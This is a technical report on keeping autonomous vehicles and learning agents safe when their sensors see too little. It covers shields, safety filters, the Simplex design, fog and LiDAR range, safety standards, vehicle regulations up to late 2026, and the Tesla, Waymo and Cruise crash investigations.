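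The shield also made learning faster in most tasks. In the trap task, an agent choosing moves at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield but reached the exit after about 47 steps with one. When a faster robot was chasing it, however, a random agent with a shield escaped only 8% of the time, because blocking dangerous moves doesn't show the agent where to go.

Shields can also lower performance. In the fuel task, the shield sent the agent back to recharge whenever it risked running out. When episodes were very short, agents without a shield scored better because they took that risk and often didn't run out.

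### Combining smaller shields

Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, divide a large problem into parts and compute a shield for each. As the agent drives, each shield tracks only the possible states in its own part, and the agent may take only actions that every shield permits. They prove that no such action leads to a bad state, provided the parts together cover every state and every possible start.

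On a 16 by 16 grid with traps, combining smaller shields instead of computing a single one reduced the computing time from 6,314 to 1,504 seconds. On a 20 by 20 grid, the single shield was unfinished after more than a day, while the smaller ones took 27 minutes. Agents with either design had no violations. During learning, however, 75% of runs were successful with the combined shields, compared with 90% with a single one.

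The proof does not guarantee that the car will always have a permitted action. In the road example, suppose a designer makes one shield for the left bend and another for the right. Each permits 7 m/s, because a car that knows the bend's direction can steer in time, so the combined shield permits it too. At the 3.5 m point, one shield permits only steering left and the other only steering right, so the combined shield permits no action. The designer therefore needs to make a single shield for roads that look the same to the sensor.

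Dividing a problem can also make a shield too strict. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) describes a square from which a robot can reach its goal safely only by going back through the previous room. A single shield for the whole building permits this, but the shields for separate rooms treat the square as having no safe route to the goal.

### What the model must include

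A shield requires a model of which events are possible, but not of how likely they are. Carr and colleagues (2022) show that a model used only to avoid bad states may include events that never happen, but must not leave out any that do. To guarantee that the agent also reaches its goal, the model must include exactly the events that can happen.

The guarantee fails if the model omits a road layout. If the example's model contained only left bends, the shield would permit 7 m/s on every road. A later reading might reveal the mistake by matching none of the model's states, which would leave the information set empty, but at 7 m/s the car has to steer before it gets that reading.

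If the model includes every possible event, the shield may have no action to permit. Suppose the brakes fail to slow the car to 4 m/s once in a thousand attempts, and the model includes this failure. The car might then arrive at 7 m/s whatever the controller does, so the starting set is no longer in the winning region.

Sensor errors have the same effect. In the reflective hallway, a wall sometimes looked like open space. If the model allows any ray to miss a wall at any time, no number of open-space readings can remove a wall from the information set, and the shield would block nearly every action. If the model leaves out missed rays, the shield permits more actions, but its guarantee does not cover the hallway, where rays do miss walls. A designer could assume that a ray never misses the same wall more than, say, three times in a row, but that assumption would need evidence from the real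 sensor.

### Filters that accept a small risk

One response is to use the probabilities in the belief and guarantee safety only with high probability. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova, 2026) does this for robots that must reach a goal and avoid unsafe areas. A particle filter represents the belief, and a safety filter changes the robot's action as little as possible while keeping the probability of entering an unsafe area during a fixed period below a chosen limit. In simulation and on a real robot, the method was safer and completed more tasks than existing planners for this kind of problem.

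Their guarantee assumes that the equations for the robot's motion and sensor are right and that the particles are independent samples from the true belief. The second assumption is exactly true only with infinitely many particles. Suppose one road in 10,000 has a hidden sharp turn and the filter uses 2,000 particles. The probability that none of them represents the turn is

$$0.9999^{2000} \approx 0.82$$

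and the filter then treats the turn as impossible. Sheng and colleagues warn of the same problem with shields that rely on particles.

*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) studies a learned filter for a vehicle that meets someone crossing the road. The person could be a pedestrian, who moves at up to 2 m/s along the road, or a Segway rider, who can reach 8 m/s. The vehicle updates the probability of each possibility as it observes the person's movements, and the filter ignores any possibility whose probability falls below a threshold. This lets the vehicle drive less cautiously than if it always allowed for a Segway.

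The filter is a neural network, so it may classify some situations incorrectly. Hu checks it with a statistical test developed by Lin and Bansal, which simulates many encounters from situations that the filter classifies as safe. If 299 independent encounters produce no collision, the collision probability is below 1% with 95% confidence. Hu improves on this by certifying and using the filter only where the vehicle's inference is likely to be reliable. Otherwise, a few situations with poor inference would force the filter to be stricter everywhere.

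This guarantee covers a limited period and applies to encounters like the simulated ones. Hu also simulated an opponent that had learned to move so that the vehicle's belief stayed close to even and the vehicle could not tell in time who was crossing. A hidden road has the same effect without an opponent, because identical readings leave the belief unchanged. If a designer applied the 0.2 threshold that Hu's example uses for the type of person to road layouts, a filter that started with a 10% belief in a sharp turn would ignore the turn from the beginning.

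Other filters work on a compressed description, learned by a network, of the sensor data. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) notes that such a filter can distinguish only what the compression keeps, and that a certificate for the compressed description doesn't automatically apply to the real system. Compression can therefore make two roads look the same even when the sensor readings differ. The method in *When World Models Lie* (2026) makes the filter more cautious when the network's predictions are found to be wrong. This helps after an error appears, but a hidden turn causes no prediction error until it comes into range.

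*Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (2026) uses a summary of past readings, instead of tracking the belief, to estimate how likely each action is to cause a violation soon. The estimate's time horizon matters because, in the road example, choosing 7 m/s causes no crash at the next step but makes a crash at the following step unavoidable on one of the two roads.

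### The Simplex design

A simpler arrangement, the Simplex design, doesn't require a list of possible roads. It has an untrusted controller that performs well, a trusted controller simple enough to check, and a monitor that switches between them. The monitor has to switch while the trusted controller can still keep the vehicle safe.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built two such systems in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. In one, a neural network balances an upright pendulum. They calculated a region of angles and speeds from which a conventional controller can bring the pendulum back to balance. When the pendulum leaves this region, the monitor switches to the conventional controller. To prevent rapid switching, it returns control to the network only once the pendulum is well inside the region.

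The other system is a small rover with a LiDAR and a camera, driving through a corridor about 2 m wide. The network and the trusted controller run on the same computer, but in separate virtual machines, which keep a fault or cyberattack on the network's side from reaching the trusted controller. The researchers limited the trusted side to LiDAR because distance estimates from cameras are less accurate and depend on lighting, and because LiDAR distances don't require a neural network to interpret them.

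Ten times a second, the trusted side reduces the LiDAR scan to three distances, one straight ahead and one 45 degrees to each side. These determine whether the rover is in one of three safety zones. The outer zone limits its speed to 1.5 m/s and the middle zone to 1 m/s. In the inner zone the rover stops, and a person has to confirm before the network can drive again.

The researchers tested three dangerous situations:

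- **Driving at a wall.** They made the rover approach a wall at close to its top speed of about 3 m/s. The zones slowed it in stages and it stopped without a collision.
- **A sudden obstacle.** They threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover. The trusted side ordered a stop within 100 milliseconds.
- **A simulated attack.** They doubled the network's speed commands, which normally do not exceed 1 m/s. The rover began to weave, and the zones limited its speed in the bends and near the walls. It finished the course without a safety stop.

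These tests show that the switching works, but they don't establish a crash rate. Because the floor was slippery, the researchers set the zone limits by experiment rather than from a proven braking model. They also kept the side zones small, since larger ones would have caused many unnecessary stops in the narrow corridor.

### A fallback with the same limited view

The monitor also has to allow for what the network might do before the next check. For example, a racing car with a 5 m sensor range that can brake at 4 m/s² is driving at 5.8 m/s with no obstacle in range. If it holds its speed for a tenth of a second and then brakes, it stops after 4.8 m. If the network instead accelerates at 4 m/s² during that tenth of a second, the car needs 5.4 m to stop, which is more than its sensor range. The monitor must therefore block the acceleration even though the car is still safe. Nesti and colleagues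 note that their pendulum monitor should account for the next step in this way. They left this out because computing time was limited and their calculated region was conservative. The problem never occurred in their experiments.

A trusted controller also can't correct a false reading that it shares with the network. On the rover, both use the same three LiDAR distances, so a reflection can hide a wall from both. A second sensor that fails under different conditions would help more than a second program that uses the same data.

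Stopping was a suitable fallback for the rover on its course because nothing was following it. It would not be suitable for the racing car with a rival close behind.

### When slowing down or looking restores options

Slowing down helps when it gives the sensor time to distinguish the possible roads before the car has to commit to one. In the road example, the direction comes into range 3 m before the bend, and steering takes half a second. The car may also have to wait up to a tenth of a second for its next decision. It can therefore take either bend if

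$$v \times (0.5 + 0.1) \le 3, \quad \text{that is, if } v \le 5 \text{ m/s}$$

A car travelling at 7 m/s needs 3 m to slow to 5 m/s at 4 m/s². It has to start braking 6 m before the bend, when the bend is still out of sensor range. If a bend could be anywhere, one could always lie just beyond the sensor's range, so the shield blocks any speed above 5 m/s along the whole road. A map showing where the bends are would allow higher speeds between them, even if it didn't show which way they turn.

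Sometimes a vehicle can take an action just to get information. In one of Carr and colleagues' grid tasks, the agent can scan the whole grid instead of moving. At one point, a robot chasing the agent could have been in so many places that the shield blocked two of the agent's moves. The agent then scanned the grid, which took only one step and reduced the number of places the robot could be.

Vahs and colleagues treat gathering information as a requirement of the task, because a robot that is too uncertain of its position can neither confirm that it has arrived nor guarantee that it will stay safe. Their robot starts at an unknown position and locates itself by touching the walls. One part of their controller steers the robot towards places where its uncertainty will shrink, and the safety filter checks those actions like any others. Touching a wall is acceptable for that robot but counts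 as a crash for a racing car.

The racing car could instead move sideways, which would let it see a turn to one side sooner but a turn to the other side later. A shield has to allow for whichever turn the car would see later, so the car is better off in the middle while both turns are possible.

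## What regulations, standards and road incidents say about perception limits

The safety arguments for the racing car and the simulated junctions hold under stated conditions, such as a fixed list of road shapes or brakes of a known strength. Researchers can choose those conditions to suit a proof. A manufacturer that puts a vehicle on public roads has to name the conditions under which the vehicle will drive itself, prevent it from driving itself under any others, and convince a regulator or outside assessor that its sensors are good enough.

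### The operational design domain

Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain, or ODD. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's account of new United Nations rules, a manufacturer's description of the ODD must cover geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and the other road users the vehicle will meet.

What happens at the edge of the ODD depends on the level of automation. SAE International's *J3016* (2016), whose vocabulary most of the industry uses, defines the levels by the roles of the driver, the automation and the rest of the vehicle. At Level 2, the driver must watch the road all the time. At Level 3, the system drives by itself inside its ODD but can ask the driver to take over. At Level 4, the system must bring the vehicle to a safe state without help.

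The assumptions behind the racing car's proof amount to an ODD. The car could check some of them, such as its speed, at any moment, but it could not check in advance that the next turn was one of the five permitted types. By the time a 100-degree turn came into sensor range, the car would already be outside its ODD.

Excluding sharp bends from the operational design domain (ODD) does not protect a car whose sensors detect a bend too late to slow down for it. The car needs a map and a reliable estimate of its position to stay off such roads. Maps don't show fog, so the car has to detect it while driving.

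### How fog shortens the range

The effect of fog on a LiDAR follows from how echoes weaken. In clear air, the echo from a large surface falls with the square of the distance. Fog also weakens the light by a factor of $e^{-\sigma R}$ on the way out and again on the way back, where $\sigma$ measures the density of the fog. If the sensor's range is $R_0$ in clear air, the echo just reaches the detection threshold when

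$$\frac{e^{-2\sigma R}}{R^2} = \frac{1}{R_0^2}, \quad\text{that is, when } R\,e^{\sigma R} = R_0$$

Meteorologists define visibility $V$ as the distance over which fog removes 95% of the light in a beam, which makes $\sigma$ about $3/V$. The table applies this to a LiDAR with a range of 150 m. The last column uses the stopping-distance formula with a half-second delay and braking at 5 m/s².

| Visibility | LiDAR range | Highest speed at which the car can stop in range |
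|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 150 m | 131 km/h |
| 500 m | 88 m | 98 km/h |
| 150 m | 52 m | 74 km/h |
| 50 m | 28 m | 52 km/h |

When fog cuts visibility to 150 m, a 150 m sensor loses two-thirds of its range, though a driver might expect it to work normally. The calculation leaves out light that the droplets scatter straight back, which can produce false echoes near the car. Foggy roads are also often wet, which lowers the speeds further.

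A loss of sensor range is hard to detect. On an empty road, a LiDAR gets no distant echoes in either clear air or fog, so the two conditions can look alike. To tell them apart, the car needs an object that is expected to be there. If its map shows a road sign 120 m ahead and the sign first returns an echo at 52 m, the range is about 52 m. The farthest echo from the road surface, the contrast in a camera image and scattered echoes from very close to the sensor can give further evidence.

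Even with a perfect fog detector, a car is in danger until it has slowed down. Suppose it enters a fog bank at 130 km/h and its sensor range drops to 52 m. Braking at 5 m/s² to 74 km/h takes about three seconds and 88 m, and during that time the car is going too fast to stop for a stationary vehicle at the edge of its range. To avoid this, it would have to slow down before entering the fog, based on a weather report or a warning from another vehicle.

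### ISO 21448 and a hidden bend

A LiDAR that reports its maximum range at an undetected bend is working as designed. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this kind of problem. Its subject is the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that performs poorly or was badly specified, although nothing in it has failed. ISO 26262, the main standard on faults in vehicle electronics, deals with problems such as broken wires and crashed processors, so it doesn't apply here.

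The standard gives engineers a procedure. The example below uses invented figures for a car on a country road with an 80 km/h speed limit.

1. **Identify the limitation.** The sensors cannot distinguish a sharp bend from a straight road until the bend is 40 m away.
2. **Find the triggering conditions.** These are the circumstances in which the limitation leads to dangerous behaviour. Here they are a sharp bend after a long straight and a wet surface, on which the car can brake at only 3 m/s².
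3. **Evaluate the hazard.** The bend is safe at up to 36 km/h in the wet. A car doing 80 km/h travels 11 m during a half-second delay and has 29 m left to brake, so it enters the bend at about 64 km/h and probably leaves its lane.
4. **Choose a remedy.** The engineers can change the sensor, the software or the ODD.
5. **Judge the remaining risk.** They compare it with a limit they set beforehand, and repeat the earlier steps if it is too high.

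In practice, engineers may instead start from a hazard and work back to the limitation. They also have to repeat the analysis after each change, because a remedy can have limitations of its own.

There are several candidates for step 4. Slowing to 61 km/h on every wet road that might have such a bend would work without any new equipment, because

$$17 \times 0.5 + \frac{17^2 - 10^2}{2\times 3} = 40 \text{ m}$$

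where 17 m/s is 61 km/h and 10 m/s is 36 km/h. The drawback is that the car is then slow on all the straight roads too. To keep driving at 80 km/h, it would need to detect the bend from 77 m. A map of bends would let it slow down only where necessary, but then its safety depends on the map.

Suppose the engineers choose the map. If the car meets a sharp bend every 50 km, the map omits one in 10,000 of these bends, and half of the omitted bends put the car off the road, there will be one such accident per million kilometres. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher would take about three million kilometres without such an accident, on routes where sharp bends are as frequent as in normal driving. Motorway driving would add distance without testing whether the map omits sharp bends, just as calibration on straight hallways did not cover the turn.

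ISO 21448 also sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them. The hidden bend was always hazardous, but engineers didn't know about it until someone identified it. Engineers reduce the number of known hazardous scenarios by analysing and modifying the system. To find unknown ones, the standard relies on road testing, simulation and reports from vehicles in use, but nobody can prove that none remain. Shields and reachability proofs have the same weakness because they don't cover roads missing from their models.

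### What a safety case must argue about perception

Manufacturers collect such analyses in a safety case, a structured argument that breaks the claim "this vehicle is acceptably safe" into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, covers safety cases for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It lists topics the safety case has to address but doesn't set a minimum sensor range or a maximum crash rate. An independent assessor checks whether the argument holds.

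The manufacturer has to argue that the sensors together supply good enough data throughout the ODD. The argument has to cover blind spots, dirt, ageing, bad weather, interference and failures that affect several sensors at once. For example, mud on a windscreen can degrade both a camera and a LiDAR behind it, so the two are not independent sources of information.

The manufacturer must next show that the software interpreting the data misses few enough objects and reports few enough false ones. It must show this for each kind of object that matters, because an average can hide a serious gap. If a test set contains 100,000 pedestrians, 100 of them in wheelchairs, a detector that misses every wheelchair user but finds everyone else still detects 99.9% of the pedestrians. When the detector is a neural network, the manufacturer also has to show that the training data covered the ODD.

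Finally, the manufacturer has to argue that the vehicle detects when its perception is poor or it is leaving its ODD, and then responds safely. Under UL 4600, the manufacturer has to check these claims against measurements from vehicles in service. If the safety case gives the detection distance for bends as 40 m but the distance measured in the field is 30 m, the manufacturer has to revise the argument.

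For the hidden bend, the main claim might be that the car can always slow down in time for a bend it has not yet detected. This depends on smaller claims about detection distance, delay, wet braking and the sharpest bend in the ODD. A proof like that of Ivanov and colleagues could support the conclusion that the car drives safely if those figures are right, but the figures have to come from measurements, because a proof that used a wrong detection distance would be weak evidence.

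This approach is flexible, and an assessor can ask about things that no fixed test includes. But two manufacturers can set different thresholds for the same risk, and an assessor may miss a limitation that the manufacturer also missed.

### Detection distances in UN Regulation No. 157

UN Regulation No. 157 sets numerical requirements for automated lane keeping systems, which are Level 3 systems for motorways and similar roads. UNECE, the UN commission under which governments negotiate vehicle rules, restricts these systems to roads where pedestrians and cyclists are prohibited and a physical barrier separates the two directions of traffic. This removes many dangers that a sensor might detect too late.

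The original version of UN R157 allowed automated lane keeping systems to drive at up to 60 km/h. *ALKS*, from the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, describes such a system as mainly a traffic-jam assistant. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021), a record of the regulation's amendments, dates the version that allows 130 km/h to January 2023.

The manufacturer must declare the system's forward detection range, measured from the front of the vehicle. The minimum range depends on the highest speed at which the system may operate. The two right-hand columns, which are not in the regulation, give the stopping distance for braking at 5 m/s² after a delay of half a second or one second.

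| Maximum speed | Minimum forward detection range | Stopping distance, 0.5 s delay | Stopping distance, 1 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 60 km/h | 46 m | 36 m | 44 m |
| 70 km/h | 50 m | 48 m | 57 m |
| 80 km/h | 60 m | 60 m | 72 m |
| 90 km/h | 75 m | 75 m | 88 m |
| 100 km/h | 90 m | 91 m | 105 m |
| 110 km/h | 110 m | 109 m | 124 m |
| 120 km/h | 130 m | 128 m | 144 m |
| 130 km/h | 150 m | 148 m | 167 m |

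At 60 km/h, the required 46 m leaves 10 m to spare with the half-second delay and is still enough with the longer one. At 130 km/h, the required 150 m leaves less than 2 m to spare with the half-second delay and is 17 m too short with the longer one. From 80 km/h upwards, the required distances are so close to those in the half-second column that the drafters probably used similar assumptions.

On a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 m/s², stopping from 130 km/h takes about 235 m even with the shorter delay. A detection range of 150 m would then support only about 103 km/h. The regulation therefore also requires the system to detect conditions that shorten its range and respond, for example by slowing down. A working-party report on GlobalAutoRegs pairs the detection ranges with strategies for adapting speed when detection or braking is impaired. The regulation has no table for fog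 or rain, so the manufacturer must work out and justify the reduced speeds.

During approval, testers check that the system detects a road user at or beyond the declared distance. This check is more useful than a sensor's advertised range, but a car or motorcycle is easier to detect than the 30 cm obstacle in the calculation based on Bansal and colleagues' work. A system could pass at 150 m and still detect a lost exhaust pipe only at a much shorter distance.

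The system must be able to deal with a sudden obstacle by itself, because asking the driver for help takes too long to make up for a short sensor range. The system has to give the driver at least ten seconds to respond before it begins its own stopping manoeuvre. At 130 km/h the car covers 361 m in that time, more than twice the required detection range.

The vehicle in front can also hide obstacles that are within detection range. In Lexploria's copy of the original text, the minimum following distance at 60 km/h is 26.7 m. Suppose a car follows a 5 m long van at that distance, and the van swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary car. The follower has a 46 m detection range, but the van blocked its view, so it has only about 32 m to stop. If it starts braking after half a second, it needs 36 m at 5 m/s² and would hit the stationary car, but at 8 m/s² it would stop in 26 m.

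### UN, EU and US rules in late 2026

Regulation No. 157 covers one kind of system on one kind of road. In June 2026, governments at the UN's vehicle forum approved much broader rules for automated driving. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous systems.

There were two votes because countries belong to two treaties. Under the 1958 agreement, which has 62 parties, a vehicle approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the United States, Canada and China are not parties to it but belong to a 1998 agreement. Countries in that agreement adopt common technical rules and then decide how to put them into national law. The text under the 1958 agreement is UN Regulation No. 185, and the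 text under the 1998 agreement is Global Technical Regulation No. 26.

As of early December 2026, Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The notice from the United Nations (2026) is dated 30 July 2026 and gives the parties six months to object. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties (at least 13) object. The secretary of the UN working party told the news agency AFP that he expected it to take effect in January 2027.

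The co-chair of the group drafting the new rules for automated driving systems (ADS) explains that they depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the forum's session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The draft requires that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision" and that the system detect and respond to relevant objects and events. Sidley points out that the draft global regulation sets no quantitative performance requirements and doesn't prescribe any technology. Each manufacturer must therefore decide how far its vehicle needs to detect, and must justify that distance. The drafting group hasn't finished its work, and its parent working party is seeking to extend the group's mandate by three years beyond June 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

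The European Union already regulates driverless vehicles through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). The regulation requires tests of how a vehicle behaves in specified traffic scenarios but does not set a general detection range. Until 2026, manufacturers could register no more than 1,500 vehicles of each type per year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted that limit for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself.

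The parking rules include tests for hidden obstacles. Testers place the smallest road user that the manufacturer says the system can detect in positions chosen from a list, which includes just behind a curve and at the top or bottom of a ramp. Other tests use moving objects that are hidden at first. The car must avoid every collision with anything on or crossing its path in the direction of travel, and may not exceed 30 km/h. At that speed, with the same delay and brakes as before, it needs 11 m to stop. If a corner leaves only 5 m in view, it has to slow to 18 km/h. The regulation doesn't give either distance. The manufacturer specifies the safety distance, the top speed and the smallest object, and the approval authority sets the criteria for passing.

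Under the same rules, a car that appears to have left its ODD, perhaps because its position estimate was briefly wrong, can continue without an emergency stop if it confirms that it is still inside.

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate afterwards and seek a recall. As of March 2026, according to Sidley, no federal regulation covered the performance of automated driving systems. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February, would expand NHTSA's authority over such systems. In January, NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) invited views on the draft UN rules, but the UN vote did not change US law.

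NHTSA's actions since then have not added a sensing requirement. In September it opened an audit, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), after Tesla began operating a car without a steering wheel or pedals in Austin, Texas. The audit examines how Tesla certified the car under the existing standards, including whether Tesla treated some of them as inapplicable. Protos' *Tesla drops 6% as Cybercab faces federal audit* (2026) notes that such an audit is not a finding of non-compliance. In October NHTSA gave the UN drafting group a list of potential chapters for a document, including ones on safety cases and system capabilities, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

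| Rules | Status in early December 2026 | Numerical detection range |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 157 | in force, up to 130 km/h | yes, 46 to 150 m |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | approved in June, objection period still running | no |
| Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | approved in June, needs national action | no |
| EU rules for driverless vehicles | in force, parking rules added in March | no general figure |
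| US federal rules | older vehicle standards, self-certification | no |

A fixed numerical requirement is easy to check but may be wrong for conditions that nobody considered when setting it. A safety case can cover those conditions, but outsiders usually can't inspect it. Crashes are one of the few occasions when details of a vehicle's perception become public.

### Tesla's driver assistance in poor visibility

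A vehicle can fail to respond to something because its sensors don't reach far enough, because another object is in the way, or because the software misinterprets the data. The remedy depends on the cause. Extending a sensor's range doesn't help when a parked van blocks its view or when the software mistakes a person for something else.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates, but it is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to supervise it. It relies on cameras. Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021 and at the same time introduced software to recognise when camera perception is poor and warn the driver.

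NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four reported crashes in glare, fog or airborne dust. Its closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine crashes, one fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect that its view was impaired, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. In the additional crashes NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead in its path or never detected it.

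Poor visibility here effectively shortens the sensor range, and the warning software did not detect the change. If glare or dust cut the detection distance to 50 m (an invented figure), a car travelling at 65 miles an hour would cover that distance in 1.7 seconds. A warning issued when the obstacle appeared would leave the driver almost no time to react and brake. To be useful, the warning has to come when visibility deteriorates, before an obstacle appears.

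Tesla started work on an update to the warning software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. NHTSA believes that other crashes may have gone unreported, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented the company from identifying them consistently.

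In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall request. The analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million, according to its opening summary (NHTSA, 2026). In July the agency sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (NHTSA, 2026), with a reply due by 12 August. It asked for the maximum distance at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also asked which conditions the system cannot recognise, and how much time passes between the first loss of visibility, the alert and the handover to the driver.

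NHTSA also asks what Tesla changed to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether the changes made the system miss more real hazards. Another question is why a 2024 update turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver who gets frequent false warnings may start to ignore them, but a quieter system may warn too late. The limit that Wan and colleagues proved for safety gates also applies to warnings, because software that receives nearly the same images in clear and degraded conditions cannot both stay quiet when conditions are clear and reliably warn when they are degraded.

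Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) says the investigation was still under way in October 2026. NHTSA has not published the detection distances it asked for, and its summaries don't establish how far away each obstacle was when the cameras could first have shown it. It is also unresolved whether radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes, although NHTSA requested everything behind an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's page were redacted or were requests for redaction.

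Later crashes should be considered separately from these nine. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked police car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active, and there is no finding that poor visibility played a part.

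### A child behind a parked car

On 23 January 2026 a driverless Waymo taxi hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to NHTSA's notice opening an investigation, the child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV during the morning drop-off, when other children and a crossing guard were nearby. Waymo reported minor injuries.

The immediate cause was occlusion, since the child was well within the car's sensor range but behind the SUV. Waymo said the taxi detected the child as soon as the child began to emerge, and braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before impact. Waymo also cited a computer model in which an attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 miles an hour.

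That comparison concerns the reaction after the child appeared. NHTSA's question was whether the taxi had been cautious enough beforehand, given the school, the time of day and the children already in view. A small difference in speed could have mattered. If the taxi had started to brake at the same distance from the child with the same force, it would have stopped in time from any speed up to

$$\sqrt{17^2 - 6^2} \approx 15.9 \text{ miles an hour}$$

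This is only a rough guide, because at a different speed the taxi would have reached the SUV at a different moment, when the child would have been somewhere else. But it shows how much approach speed matters when someone steps out at close range. A planner like Orzechowski and colleagues' could allow for this by assuming there is a pedestrian behind the SUV, though they did not test that case.

The opening notice does not show whether Waymo's software allowed for a hidden child or, if it did, what speed it would have classed as safe. Waymo's figures also come from its own description of the collision.

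### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked but hit her and stopped. It then dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) while trying to pull over.

Cruise explained the second movement in its recall report for 950 vehicles, filed with NHTSA the following month. The software had classified the collision as a side impact, after which it was designed in some cases to move the car out of traffic. The car should have stayed where it was because it had run someone over.

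Sensor range did not contribute to this error, because the woman was touching the car. Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash for Cruise, found that her feet and lower legs were visible to a camera on the left side of the taxi from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify them as part of a person or keep track of them. The main failure after the first impact was therefore that the software misinterpreted the camera images, although most of her body was out of view.

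The first impact began with the other driver and left the taxi very little time to respond. The error in classifying the collision explains only why the taxi moved again afterwards. The recall report doesn't show what the software would have done if it had recognised the legs but still recorded a side impact.

For the recall, Cruise changed the software so that its cars would remain stationary after certain collisions. If a car has just been hit and cannot tell whether someone is underneath, staying put is usually safe either way, though it blocks a lane.
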